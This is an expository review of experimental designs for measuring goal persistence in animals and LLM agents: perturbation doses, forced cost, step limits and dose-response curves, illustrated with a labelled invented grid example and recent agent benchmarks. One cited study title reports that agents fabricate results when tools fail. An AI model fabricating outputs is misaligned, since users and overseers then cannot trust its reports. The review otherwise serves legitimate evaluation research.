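# Graded perturbations and recovery scores in experiments on goal persistence in AI agents

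## What a goal-persistence experiment measures

Goal persistence here means continuing to pursue an outcome by other means after the original means fail. To test for it, an experimenter lets an agent begin a task, changes something partway through so that the agent's original method fails, and observes whether the agent reaches the same outcome another way. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a large language model (LLM) that writes code or operates a computer.

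William James (1918) described this idea in *The Principles of Psychology*, whose preface dates from 1890, by comparing iron filings with a lover. Filings near a magnet fly to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, soon climbs it or finds another way to reach her. In James's second comparison, air bubbles and a frog meet the same obstacle, a jar inverted in a pail of water. The bubbles rise, lodge under the jar and stay there, while the frog explores until it swims down and out under the rim. James described the behavior of the frog and the lover as "the fixed end, the varying means".

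James also observed that Romeo, with nothing in the way, moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings move towards the magnet. An experimenter therefore cannot tell the two apart from undisturbed behaviour and has to put something in the way. James went further and took "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" as the mark of a mind, but one can use his test without accepting that conclusion.

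### From a criterion to a test

James offered a criterion for whether a thing has a mind, while the biologist Michael Levin wants to measure how much agency it has. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) nevertheless credits James with the view that intelligence comes in degrees and lies in reaching "the same goal by different means". *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) gives a fuller account of Levin's framework, known as TAME. Levin holds that a system's degree of agency should be determined by experiment, and that the useful questions are "how much" and "what kind".

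Levin illustrates the test with a dog at a fence and its target on the other side. To get around the fence, the dog must first move farther from the target. A dog that accepts only steps that shorten the distance will stay at the fence, stuck at what Levin calls a local maximum, a position better than every neighbouring one but still short of the goal. To get out, the dog has to accept a worse position for a while, which Levin calls "a measurable degree of patience or foresight" and draws as an energy barrier, a hump that the dog must cross.

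That suggests a procedure in which the experimenter chooses the space the system moves in, defines a region of it as the goal, puts a barrier in between, and raises the barrier until the system no longer gets across. The space doesn't have to be physical. Levin's favourite case is a flatworm in a barium solution, which destroys its head. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, after changing the activity of relatively few genes, so the space it moves through is the range of possible gene activity. The drawing of the dog has no data or units, and it doesn't show how to measure the height of the barrier for an agent that edits spreadsheets.

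Researchers also disagree about what to count. Levin defines persistence as the capacity to reach a goal state despite perturbations. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define it as how much likelier an entity is, after a perturbation, to move towards the goal than away from it, compared with chance. The two definitions should mostly agree for a bacterium drifting in open fluid, but they differ for the dog, because the first steps of a sensible detour lead away from the goal and so count against the dog on Lee and McShea's measure. Their basic version assumes open space, and they note that boundaries require a correction. In an experiment with walls, it is safer to score whether and when the agent reaches the goal than which way it turns next.

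### Why one obstacle tells little

Wolfgang Köhler, a pioneer of the study of animal problem-solving, tested a dog on a real version of Levin's fence. According to *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, the dog kept pushing against a small wire fence when a highly desired object lay directly behind it; "the very nearness" of the object blocked the solution. *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs* notes that dogs and chickens find the detour easier when the target is farther away, and that dogs and cats cope better with opaque barriers than with transparent ones. The barrier's shape and material also often change performance, according to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*. So an experimenter who used one fence and one target position could conclude that dogs go round obstacles or that they don't,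 depending on where the target was.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with language models in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a model a list of small coding tasks, such as counting the words that start with a vowel. They wrote the program up to the equals sign of the relevant line, then added a few more characters, and the model had to continue from there. An "aligned" prefix could begin a correct solution (`len(`). An "easy" prefix was harmless (`0 +`). A "hard" prefix pointed towards the wrong operation (`len(w)`), but the model could still recover, for instance by multiplying the added part by zero. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized coding model, adapted and completed the task in about 97% of cases with aligned prefixes, 63% with easy ones and 15% with hard ones.

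Each of those figures alone would give a different impression of the model. The choice of obstacle can even change which of two models scores higher. On easy prefixes, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct beat Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct 66% to 57%, but on hard prefixes it lost 12% to 21%.

Recording only whether an agent succeeds has its own problems. Lee and McShea point out that a random walker in one or two dimensions will reach any target eventually, so a single arrival with no time limit isn't evidence that the walker was pursuing the target. They therefore examine how much longer the path gets as the starting distance grows. Their measures are also statistical, using many trajectories of one entity or the movements of a whole population. A success rate also doesn't show how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) the agent used. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that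 one model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens on average in successful runs under perturbation than in successful undisturbed runs. The median hardly changed, so a small number of successful runs with very high token use accounted for the increase.

Researchers studying goal persistence typically vary the size of the obstacle and score how well the agent recovers, as well as whether it persists in its goal.

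### The five parts of the experiment

The experiment first needs a task that gives the agent an outcome to reach and more than one way to reach it. At least one of those ways must still work after the disturbance. If none does, the agent will fail even if it persists, so its failure can't be used to measure persistence.

A perturbation is a change the experimenter makes to the task environment, tools or observations while the agent is working. In a baseline run, the same agent does the same task without the perturbation.

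The dose is the size of the perturbation on a stated scale, such as the number of extra steps it forces or parts it breaks. When the experimenter can work out the best possible reroute, a natural scale is the extra steps or resources that even this reroute would need. Sen Sharma and colleagues used a scale that ranks hard prefixes above easy ones but doesn't measure how much harder they are.

A recovery score needs a definition of recovery, because studies use the word for different things. It may mean returning to effective progress or reaching the outcome, in either case after a perturbation the agent actually encountered, and each study must specify which. Sen Sharma and colleagues scored only the disturbed piece of code and did not let the model write out any reasoning first. They found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct often got back on track on the next line, sometimes by overwriting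 the incorrect variable. Some of those failures might have counted as recoveries with a longer window, so the 15% figure measures immediate repair and is little evidence of whether the final program was correct.

Retention is the success rate under perturbation divided by the success rate in baseline runs. The half-success dose is the dose at which retention falls to one half. Recovery cost is the number of steps or tokens, or the amount of time, the agent uses from the perturbation to recovery, usually compared with the minimum possible. A run is censored if it ends before a recovery is observed, so only a lower bound on its recovery time is known.

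The last part is the outcome rule, the criterion for counting a final result as the one the agent was pursuing. The experimenter has to fix it before the runs, because someone who has already seen the results could call whatever the agent produced its goal. For most of their perturbations, Xu and colleagues kept each benchmark's own check, which is based on the final answer or the state of the environment and not on the sequence of actions. If the check required the original sequence, any agent that took a different route would fail.

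### Robustness, retrying and ability

Robustness means that performance holds up under disturbance, whatever the reason. Xu and colleagues measured it in ten models on two sets of office and software tasks. Each task had an undisturbed version and twelve edited versions, one for each kind of perturbation. Every model lost some performance, on average 21.8% of its undisturbed score on one set and 26.4% on the other. Some of the edits only added irrelevant text. An agent that ignores such text can keep its score without changing how it pursues the goal, which is good but isn't evidence of goal persistence. The edits were also part of the task materials, so an edit could lower the score of a run in which the agent had never found a working approach.

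Retrying means repeating the same means. The filings do this, in a sense, and so does an agent that calls a dead web service forty times. James described a case in which retrying is followed by a change of means. A frog without a brain will wipe acid off its knee with the foot on the same side. After the experimenter removes that foot, the frog moves the stump ineffectually, and then many frogs pause and wipe the spot with the other foot. The stump movements are retries. The frog changes means only when it uses the other foot, and the pause is part of the time that change takes.

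Retries can look like persistence in the final score because each one gives the agent another chance to succeed. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took desktop tasks that a computer-operating agent had failed and let it continue from various earlier points. With few attempts, resuming partway clearly beat starting over. The gap narrowed as attempts increased, because repeated restarts also succeed occasionally. An experimenter who wants to observe rerouting should therefore limit the number of attempts and block the original method permanently, since an agent can get past a temporary fault just by trying again.

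Persistence is harder to separate from ability. An agent may fail because it has dropped the goal, or because it still has the goal but cannot find or carry out a new route to it. Baseline runs show only that it could manage the old route. Bang and colleagues put agents into error states and found that they seldom restored an earlier sound state on their own, but that an explicit recovery procedure raised the success rate more than tenfold. They concluded that the agents were able to recover but lacked the tendency to do so. This seems at least partly right, but the procedure also gave the agents a view of the state to return to and notes on what the screen did not show, so the gain cannot be credited to the instruction to recover alone.

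Sen Sharma and colleagues have more direct evidence, though only from a few cases. They built a probe that turns some of a model's internal activity into words. In several runs where the model followed `0 +` with nonsense about complex numbers, the probe still described the task correctly. Strengthening the same internal signal returned the model to the task in some of those runs and made no difference in others. So in at least some failures at an obstacle, the model still represents the goal.

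The opposite error is to credit an agent with a goal because its actions persist. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaces the task and checks whether the agent continues with actions that belonged to the old one. This carry-over is persistence of a habit, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, increased it in all three test environments. The check complements an obstacle test because the agent should change its actions in both, but its goal should change only when the task is replaced.

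### An invented example: the parcel

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent carries a parcel across a grid to room A along a route of 10 steps. After step 4, a wall appears and lengthens the shortest remaining route from 6 steps to 6 + d. The dose d, the number of steps the wall adds, is 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The values are all even because any detour between the same two squares of a grid adds an even number of steps. Runs with d = 0 have no wall and serve as the baseline.

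Each level has 100 runs. The agent has at most 40 steps after the wall appears, or after step 4 in baseline runs, which is enough for even the longest detour. Under the outcome rule, a run succeeds if the parcel reaches room A within that limit, by any route.

| Dose d (extra steps forced) | Shortest remaining route | Runs | Successes (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 88 |
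| 4 | 10 | 100 | 81 |
| 8 | 14 | 100 | 60 |
| 16 | 22 | 100 | 27 |

Real studies use similar settings with messier rules. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grid puzzle in which hazards can spread, the agent can be teleported mid-episode, and it is penalized for looking further ahead. The invented grid omits these rules so that the forced cost is known exactly. Its success counts still do not show how the failed runs ended. The agent may have pushed at the wall for 40 steps, wandered off, or been two squares from room A when it reached the limit.

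## How the size of a perturbation is defined

In the invented parcel example, anyone with a map of the grid can check the dose. Most experimenters use rougher scales, such as the number of broken tools or edited steps, or the size of an obstacle in centimetres. Their choice of scale limits what they can conclude when one dose has a worse effect than another.

Some scales only rank perturbations by size. Others have a true zero and equal units, so one perturbation can be described as twice as large as another. Even then, doubling the measured size may not double the disruption. Four broken tools are twice as many as two, but if the agent needs only one tool and it is broken in both cases, the agent faces the same problem.

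| Scale | What the experimenter counts | Order or ratio | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named levels | Layouts labelled easy, medium or hard | Order only | How far apart the levels are |
| Broken parts | Tools, files or links out of action | Ratio, for the count | Which parts the agent needed |
| Share of steps altered | Edited steps divided by all steps | Ratio, for the share | How much each step matters |
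| Obstacle size | Radius or width | Ratio, for the length | Whether the obstacle is in the way |
| Forced detour | Extra steps on the best remaining route | Ratio | How hard that route is to find |
| Failure probability | Chance that a call fails | Ratio, for the probability | How many retries it takes to get through |
| Duration | Seconds or calls until the fault clears | Ratio, for the time | Whether the agent can simply wait |
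| Price | Extra charge for using the original route | Ratio, in one currency | Whether the agent minds paying |

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses named levels for the grid layouts through which a language model steers a simulated robot. One layout has a barrier to walk round, and another, called Medium, has an S-shaped channel between two blocks of obstacles. The S-shaped channel is presumably harder, but the names don't indicate how much harder. Some benchmarks have levels with no order because they vary the kind of fault rather than its size. ToolMaze, for instance, combines visible or hidden faults with temporary or permanent ones.

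Failure probability is an uneven scale for the size of a perturbation. If each call fails independently with probability q, the agent needs an average of 1/(1 − q) calls to get one through. That is 2 calls at q = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At q = 1 no number of calls is enough, so the agent has to find another route instead of retrying. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used both transient and persistent faults. After the first failure, the transient faults (timeouts, network errors, locked databases) cleared on half of all retries, and the persistent faults never cleared.

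Duration has the same break. An agent can wait out a short outage, but one that lasts past the end of the task is effectively permanent. A price rise never closes the original route, so an agent that keeps paying has not failed. Raising the price is therefore a good way to find the point at which an agent switches routes, but it is a poor test of whether the agent is able to switch.

### Forced cost and obstacle size

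To compute forced cost, the experimenter takes the agent's position at the moment of the perturbation, finds the cheapest way to the outcome from there, and does so twice:

forced cost = minimum remaining cost with the perturbation − minimum remaining cost without it

The forced cost of the largest wall in the invented example is 22 − 6 = 16 steps. Where the experimenter can compute the best reroute, forced cost is the easiest scale to interpret, because it uses the same unit as the length of the agent's path. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to reach room A after that wall appears. It needed 6 steps anyway, the wall forced 16 more, and the agent wasted the other 8. A forced cost of zero means that an equally short alternative was available.

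Forced cost roughly measures Levin's energy barrier, but it doesn't capture how far a detour first leads away from the target. If two detours each add 16 steps, an agent like Levin's dog will have more trouble with the one that first leads farther away.

An obstacle's size is a poor measure of how far it sets the agent back. A wide obstacle near an open door may force two extra steps, while a narrow one in a corridor may force twenty. Size also depends on what is measured, since doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its cross-sectional area by four and its volume by eight.

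Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, used obstacle size as their scale. They trained a simulated robot arm to bring its tip to a target without touching a sphere placed at random in the workspace. The sphere was there from the start, so the experiment tested task difficulty rather than the response to a mid-task change. As the sphere's radius rose from 2.5 to 30 cm, the share of targets reached fell from 88.0% to 78.1%. The decline persisted when they took each target from a pose that the arm could hold. This ensures that the arm can be at the target, which they describe as guaranteeing reachability, but they mention no check that a collision-free path leads there from the starting pose.

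Another of their results shows that the sphere's radius is only loosely connected to the detour it forces. An arm trained without any obstacle still reached 60.3% of targets without a collision when the sphere had a radius of 30 cm, because in those episodes the sphere was off the arm's usual path and forced no detour. A larger radius therefore raised both the chance that the sphere was in the way and the length of the detour when it was.

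The fall from 88.0% to 78.1% is also a difference between agents, because Weihing and Eivazi trained a separate set of arms for each size. The arms trained on 30 cm spheres reached 80.3% of targets when tested with 10 cm spheres, 2.2 points better than on their own size, which is about the spread between training runs. The arms trained without obstacles dropped much further over the full range of sizes, from 84.4% to 60.3%. Measuring how perturbation size affects an agent requires testing the same agent at every size.

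### Finding the best reroute

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, computed the minimum for every task. Their tasks required GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to cross grids of 7 to 15 squares a side with varying wall density. They found the shortest path on each grid with A* search, a standard path-finding algorithm.

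That worked because the agent saw the whole grid. If an agent can't see where a wall ends, even a perfect agent may try the wrong side first, so the shortest path on the experimenter's map understates how many steps the agent needs. When Arghal and colleagues hid the distant parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. Arghal and colleagues left hidden grids out of the main study because they could not separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

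They also ran a check that would suit any dose scale. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the shortest path length, and found no significant difference in success or accuracy. The equivalent for the parcel would be to keep the forced cost at 8 steps while changing the wall's shape and position. If success changed, something other than forced cost would be affecting it. This would be a harder test than theirs, because rotating a grid preserves its whole structure as well as its path length.

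Many office and software tasks have no map that can be searched for the shortest route. The experimenter can instead write a workaround by hand and count its steps. The best reroute can't take more steps than this workaround, so subtracting the undisturbed minimum from the count gives an upper limit on the extra steps the perturbation forces, as long as that minimum is exact. Kaynar and colleagues designed an alternative path for each of their 30 tasks, but they graded the tasks by the minimum number of tool calls needed without a fault, which ranged from 2 to 7. Repeating the count with the fault in place and subtracting the original minimum would give the number of extra calls the fault forces.

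The size of a perturbation can also be measured by how many extra steps it adds in practice. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into multi-step tool tasks and compared the number of steps with the same model's clean runs. A timeout added 0.53 steps on average, a missing tool 1.47 and a renamed parameter 1.85. These figures can rank the faults, but they measure the agents' responses, including any wasted steps. Using them as perturbation sizes for the same agents would be circular, so the experimenter should take them from a separate reference agent. If even that isn't practical, the experimenter can use named levels, as long as nobody later treats the gaps between them as equal.

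### Equal doses of different kinds

Kaynar and colleagues tested four models with nine types of fault, each aimed at a single tool call. If the size of a perturbation is the number of broken parts, every run had a perturbation of size one. But the agents reached the correct answer in 60.0% of runs with a timeout and in only 6.6% of runs where the operating system denied permission to read a file. Not every fault suited every task, so the tasks may explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. The perturbation that a given fault delivered also varied between runs. The fault that returned only part of the data fired in 307 runs, and in 84 of those it changed nothing, for instance because the full result had only one row.

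In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tried to hold severity constant while comparing kinds of perturbation. They rewrote 1,530 questions in mathematics and multi-step reading before giving them to an agent. Meaning-bearing edits paraphrased the question or swapped in synonyms. Presentation edits reordered clauses, changed the formatting or inserted an irrelevant sentence. All the edits were meant to preserve the correct answer, so "meaning-bearing" refers to the words edited, not to a change in the question's meaning. They then counted how often the agent's answer to an edited question differed from its answer to the original.

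The edits varied widely in size. Edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two texts relative to their length, averaged 0.078 for formatting and 0.480 for paraphrase. Zhang and Guo therefore matched meaning-bearing and presentation edits by size within each of 68 cells. Most cells were a single combination of model, benchmark and agent design, and a few extra ones covered alternative generators of the edits. Within each cell, they sorted the edits into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers of each kind from each bin. If a bin held eight of one kind and five of the other, they kept five of each. They then recalculated the difference between the two kinds on the matched set.

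Meaning-bearing edits changed the answer more often than other edits did. The gap was 18.90 percentage points before edits were matched for size and 19.69 after, and the matched gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Matching by word overlap, similarity of meaning or change in length gave gaps between 18.9 and 20.9 points. So edit size doesn't account for the difference, and a single curve for "amount of text changed" would have averaged two different responses.

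The size of the gap is less certain. Outside the Qwen family of models, it was 11.10 points. On an eleventh model that Zhang and Guo had held back, it averaged about one point in the four cells where they expected it. When a second judge model re-examined a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells. The method is still worth copying. It also shows a limit of defining size by forced cost. A paraphrase that leaves the solution unchanged forces no extra work, yet the agents' answers still changed.

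### Checking the score against known damage

An agent's success may appear to fall as the dose rises partly because of the metric used to score it. *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics for this problem by damaging written workflows by known amounts and checking whether the scores fell in proportion. The study used 4,973 reference workflows, each a list of steps with their dependencies. It removed, merged or reworded 10, 30 or 50% of the steps, and did not have an agent run the damaged workflows.

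When 10%, 30% and 50% of the steps were missing, the intended scores were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Graph F1, which measures how much of the reference structure survives, gave 0.90, 0.76 and 0.61, a steady decline but a shallower one than intended. A language model judge gave 0.64, 0.36 and 0.32, dropping sharply at 10% and barely changing between 30% and 50%. An experimenter who used this judge to score an agent's plans could mistake the small change between 30% and 50% for resilience in the agent. The judge was more accurate than Graph F1 for reworded steps, where the structure is intact and the score should stay at 1. The judge's scores stayed at 0.98 or above, while Graph F1 fell to 0.85 at the 50% level because it failed to match some of the reworded steps to the originals.

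Kanda and colleagues rounded up the number of steps to edit. The median workflow had six steps, so its three perturbation levels were one, two and three edited steps, or 17, 33 and 50%. Going by the percentage labels, the largest perturbation is five times the smallest, but in a six-step workflow it is three times. Kanda and colleagues also state that severity is the share of steps edited, not the risk in carrying out the workflow. Under this definition, losing a step that backs up a database counts the same as losing one that sends a thank-you note.

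### Timing, detection and solvability

A dose can look harmful because of its timing. In Kraishan's study, timeouts and corrupted values occurred at a median of step 2, while missing tools and renamed parameters occurred at a median of step 5, because they could take effect only when the agent called a particular tool. Agents matched the end state of a clean run in 59.6% of runs with a timeout and 39.9% of runs with a missing tool, but the difference may reflect the timing of the fault as well as its kind. A late fault leaves the agent with less of its budget and more finished work to undo. The parcel example avoids this problem by raising every wall after step 4. If the timing can't be fixed, the experimenter should record it and compare runs disturbed at similar points.

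Triggering a fault on a particular call also means that some runs never encounter it. In Kraishan's experiment, missing tools took effect in only 71% of the runs assigned to them, and the analysis excluded the rest. Kaynar and colleagues kept such runs, including 118 of 2,100 in which the agent never made the targeted call. Keeping these runs makes the average perturbation smaller than the assigned one, but excluding them lets the agent's own choices partly determine which runs count.

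An agent also has to notice the change before it can deliberately respond. Kraishan had a judge model read what the agent wrote after the fault, without telling the judge whether a fault had occurred. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of clean runs, where the call had worked, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. Timing doesn't explain the gap, since timeouts and corrupted values occurred at the same median step and their rates still differed by about 33 points.

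A larger dose can do less harm than a smaller one because the agent is more likely to notice it. For example, an agent may miss a price that is wrong by 20% but catch one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the experiment is about rerouting, the simplest remedy is to announce the perturbation equally clearly at every dose.

An experimenter can also block the last open route by accident. Arghal and colleagues' densest grids were mazes without loops, which have exactly one route between any two squares. A new wall on that route would leave no way through, so its forced cost would be infinite. Kraishan tried to prevent this by making each fault occur only once, with later calls working normally. But he also describes a missing tool as the only fault that a retry can't fix, which is hard to reconcile with the tool working again on the next call. If the tool stayed missing, the recovery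 rate may be low partly because some tasks had no other route. The safest check is to run a solver or a scripted workaround on every perturbed task, with the fault in place, and report the unsolvable tasks separately.

### The step limit

The parcel runs all end 40 steps after the wall appears. This limit is 6.7 times the minimum number of steps at d = 0 and 1.8 times the minimum at d = 16. A large dose is therefore harder in two ways, because the agent has farther to go and fewer steps to spare for mistakes. The fall from 90 successes to 27 combines the two effects. The table uses the invented example's numbers to compare the fixed limit with a limit of 1.5 times the minimum, the rule that Arghal and colleagues used to cut off agents that were moving back and forth.

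| Dose d | Minimum steps | 40-step limit as a multiple of the minimum | Spare steps, fixed limit | Limit of 1.5 × minimum | Spare steps, scaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.7 | 34 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.0 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | 14 | 2.9 | 26 | 21 | 7 |
| 16 | 22 | 1.8 | 18 | 33 | 11 |

Scaling the limit keeps the multiple constant but leaves fewer spare steps on short routes. A two-step wrong turn uses four steps, including the way back, which is enough to fail a run at d = 0 but not at d = 16. A scaled limit makes sense if agents make mistakes at a steady rate per step. If most of the wasted steps come from noticing the wall once and replanning, a better limit is the minimum plus a constant, such as 34 spare steps at every dose.

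Kraishan's figures suggest that the choice matters, but they don't show how much. He stopped every run at 15 tool calls. 23.2% of clean runs reached that cap, compared with 31.7% of runs with a renamed parameter, the fault that added the most steps. The cap can't fully explain the differences in recovery, because runs with a missing tool reached it slightly less often (29.3%) than runs with a renamed parameter but recovered far less often.

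An experimenter rarely knows in advance which kind of mistake will dominate, so it is better to set a generous limit, record the step at which each run arrives, and apply stricter limits afterwards. In the invented example, 1.5 times the minimum is always below the 40-step limit, so the experimenter could apply that rule to the existing runs. A limit of four times the minimum would require new runs at d = 8 and d = 16, where it would be 56 and 88 steps. The agent should not know the limit, since an agent that expects to run out of steps may choose a different route or give up early.

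## Dose-response designs and the curves they produce

Measuring the success rate at several doses gives a curve that shows how quickly performance falls as the perturbation grows, provided that nothing else changes with the dose. In the invented parcel example, the runs with a 16-step detour should differ from those with a 2-step detour only in the wall.

The design needs a dose of zero. The parcel agent fails 10 of 100 runs with no wall, and 12 of 100 when the wall adds two steps. An experimenter who skipped the undisturbed runs might attribute all 12 failures to the wall.

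The experimenter then assigns doses to runs at random. If the long detours all fell on awkward grids, or on the last day of testing after the model's provider had changed something, the curve would mix those effects with the effect of the dose. Each dose also needs many runs, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can pass a task on one run and fail it on another.

Learning is another problem, since an agent that has met one obstacle may watch for the next. With animals, the experimenter can use a separate group for each dose. With a language model, the experimenter only needs to start every run with an empty context and delete any notes or files from earlier runs. The experimenter can also save a run after step 4, copy it, and continue the copies under different doses, which is impossible with animals. Differences in the first four steps then can't affect the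 comparison. Because copies of one run are related, the analysis should compare them as a set.

### Fixed obstacles and rising prices

*Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) describes a project at Columbia University that kept an obstacle constant and varied a rat's reason for crossing it. The obstacle was a ten-inch tunnel with an electrified floor that gave a fixed shock. It separated the rat's compartment from an incentive at the far end of the box. The experimenters varied the incentive (food, water, a mate, or a litter) or the time the rat had gone without it. They counted crossings in a 20-minute test and carried the rat back to the start after each one.

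In the parcel example, the goal instead stays the same and the obstacle grows. Frances Holden's earlier study with the Columbia box also varied the obstacle, using low, medium and high shocks, and her results helped Warden choose the standard shock.

The Columbia group tried to give every rat the same dose. Rats differ in skin resistance, so the same voltage can deliver very different currents. To reduce the effect of these differences, the group put a very large fixed resistance in the circuit. They calculated that with 500 volts and 4 million ohms, a rat with a skin resistance of 5,000 ohms would receive only 0.12% less current than a rat with 100 ohms. With only 100 ohms in the circuit and 28 volts, the highest setting in an earlier apparatus by the psychologist Moss, the difference would be 96%.

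An early version of the box, without walls between the compartments, also produced crossings that had little to do with food. Rats that had gone hungry for one to three days dashed over the grill as soon as the experimenters put them down, then ignored the food and tried to climb out or crouched in a corner. They seemed to be fleeing the electrified end of the box, but anyone counting only crossings would have mistaken this for strong hunger. The behaviour stopped when the experimenters added partitions and a short wait before each trial.

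In *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, Hodos (1961) had four rats press a lever for a reward. Within a session, each reward required a fixed number of presses more than the one before. Hodos varied the concentration and volume of the reward and measured the longest run of presses that a rat completed before it stopped, now known as the breakpoint. The breakpoint was related to both the reward and how deprived the rat was.

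A breakpoint is easy to measure in one session, and it suits questions about how much an animal will work for a reward. But the highest work requirement always comes last, when the animal may be tired or full. In later experiments with rats, larger volumes of liquid raised the breakpoint when the requirement rose in big steps, but lowered it when the steps were small, because the rats drank so much along the way.

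In the invented parcel example, the equivalent would be to lengthen the detour by two steps after each delivery until the agent gave up. By the time it reached the 16-step detour, the agent would have completed seven shorter ones, and its context would be full of them. A breakpoint of 16 would then be the detour length at which one experienced agent stopped, whereas a half-success dose would come from fresh agents in separate runs, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to agree.

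### Fitting a curve to the parcel runs

A common way to summarize results from separate runs is a curve borrowed from pharmacology:

S(d) = S0 / (1 + (d/d50)^h)

S(d) is the success rate at dose d, and S0 is the success rate with no perturbation. At the half-success dose, d50, the denominator is 2, so the success rate is half of S0. The parcel agent starts at 90%, so its success rate at d50 is 45%. The exponent h sets how steeply success falls around d50.

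Two of the invented data points are enough for a rough fit by hand. Rearranging the formula gives

(S0 − S) / S = (d/d50)^h

The left side is the number of baseline successes the agent lost divided by the number it kept. At d = 8 it lost 30 of its 90 successes and kept 60, a ratio of 0.5. At d = 16 it lost 63 and kept 27, a ratio of 2.33. Doubling the dose multiplied the ratio by 4.67. Since 2^h must equal 4.67, h is about 2.2. Substituting this h into the equation for d = 8 gives a d50 of about 11 extra steps.

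| Dose d | Successes in 100 runs (invented) | 95% interval for the success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 83–94% | 90% |
| 2 | 88 | 80–93% | 88% |
| 4 | 81 | 72–87% | 81% |
| 8 | 60 | 50–69% | 60% |
| 16 | 27 | 19–36% | 27% |

The points lie on the curve because they are invented. Success rates from real runs would scatter around it by several percentage points, as the intervals suggest. Even with 100 runs, 60 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 69%.

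The fitted values are therefore also uncertain. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 9 to 13 steps for d50 and 1.5 to 3 for h. With 20 runs at each dose, the interval for d50 would be about 8 to 16, covering most of the upper half of the tested range.

The choice of doses also affects whether the half-success dose, d50, can be estimated. Here d50 is 11, which lies between two doses that the experimenter tested. If the largest wall had added only 8 steps, the agent would still have kept two thirds of its successes, and any figure for d50 would have been a guess beyond the tested range. The experimenter could then report only that d50 is greater than 8.

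### Thresholds, plateaus and reversals

With h = 2.2, the invented agent's retention falls from 90% to 10% as the detour grows from about 4 to 30 steps, if the curve holds beyond the tested range. With h = 10 and the same d50, retention would fall that far between about 9 and 14 steps. A drop that sharp looks like a threshold and would suggest a fixed limit, perhaps on how many moves the agent can plan ahead, or perhaps only on how many steps the experimenter allows.

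A gentle curve can result from averaging over sharp thresholds. On each grid, the agent might always succeed up to some dose and always fail beyond it. If that dose differed between grids, the average over many grids would slope smoothly even though no single grid's curve did. Plotting each grid separately would show the thresholds.

Success may also stop falling at a level above zero. The formula can't describe this plateau because its curve keeps falling towards zero. The experimenter has to add a constant for the lower level. A plateau may mean that the extra dose no longer reaches the agent. Suppose the experimenter had measured the parcel wall by its length in squares, and the room had a back door. Once the wall was long enough to make the back door the shortest way in, lengthening it further would add no steps to the agent's route.

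The formula also cannot represent a curve that falls and then rises. A rise could be real, perhaps because the agent notices large changes sooner, but it can easily be noise. If the true success rate is 60% at each of two doses, with 100 runs per dose, chance alone produces a gap of ten points or more between the observed rates about one time in seven.

### Grids that are harder from the start

Arghal and colleagues varied both the size of a grid and the density of its walls, combining five sizes with six densities. They made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. Runs on the same grid tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 runs on ten grids carry less information than 100 runs on 100 grids would.

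The main score was the share of moves that lay on a shortest route. The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity, then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on that map. The table averages over grid sizes.

| Wall density | Moves on a shortest route | Wrong moves that fit the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|
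| 0.0 | 100.0% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points between densities of 0.2 and 0.8, and by another 18 in the final step to a maze without loops. It also fell with grid size, from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, with most of the drop between 9 and 13 squares a side. Arghal and colleagues crossed the two factors so that they could examine each with the other held constant. They also examined the distance left to the goal, which had much effect only on the larger grids.

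At low densities, most of the wrong moves made sense on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model had misread the grid and was still heading for the goal. In the mazes, just over a third of the wrong moves made sense on the map. Chance probably explains part of both declines, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid are usually equally good. A careless agent therefore scores well there, and many of its moves make sense even on a bad map. The reconstruction was also coarse, with about 70% of squares correct.

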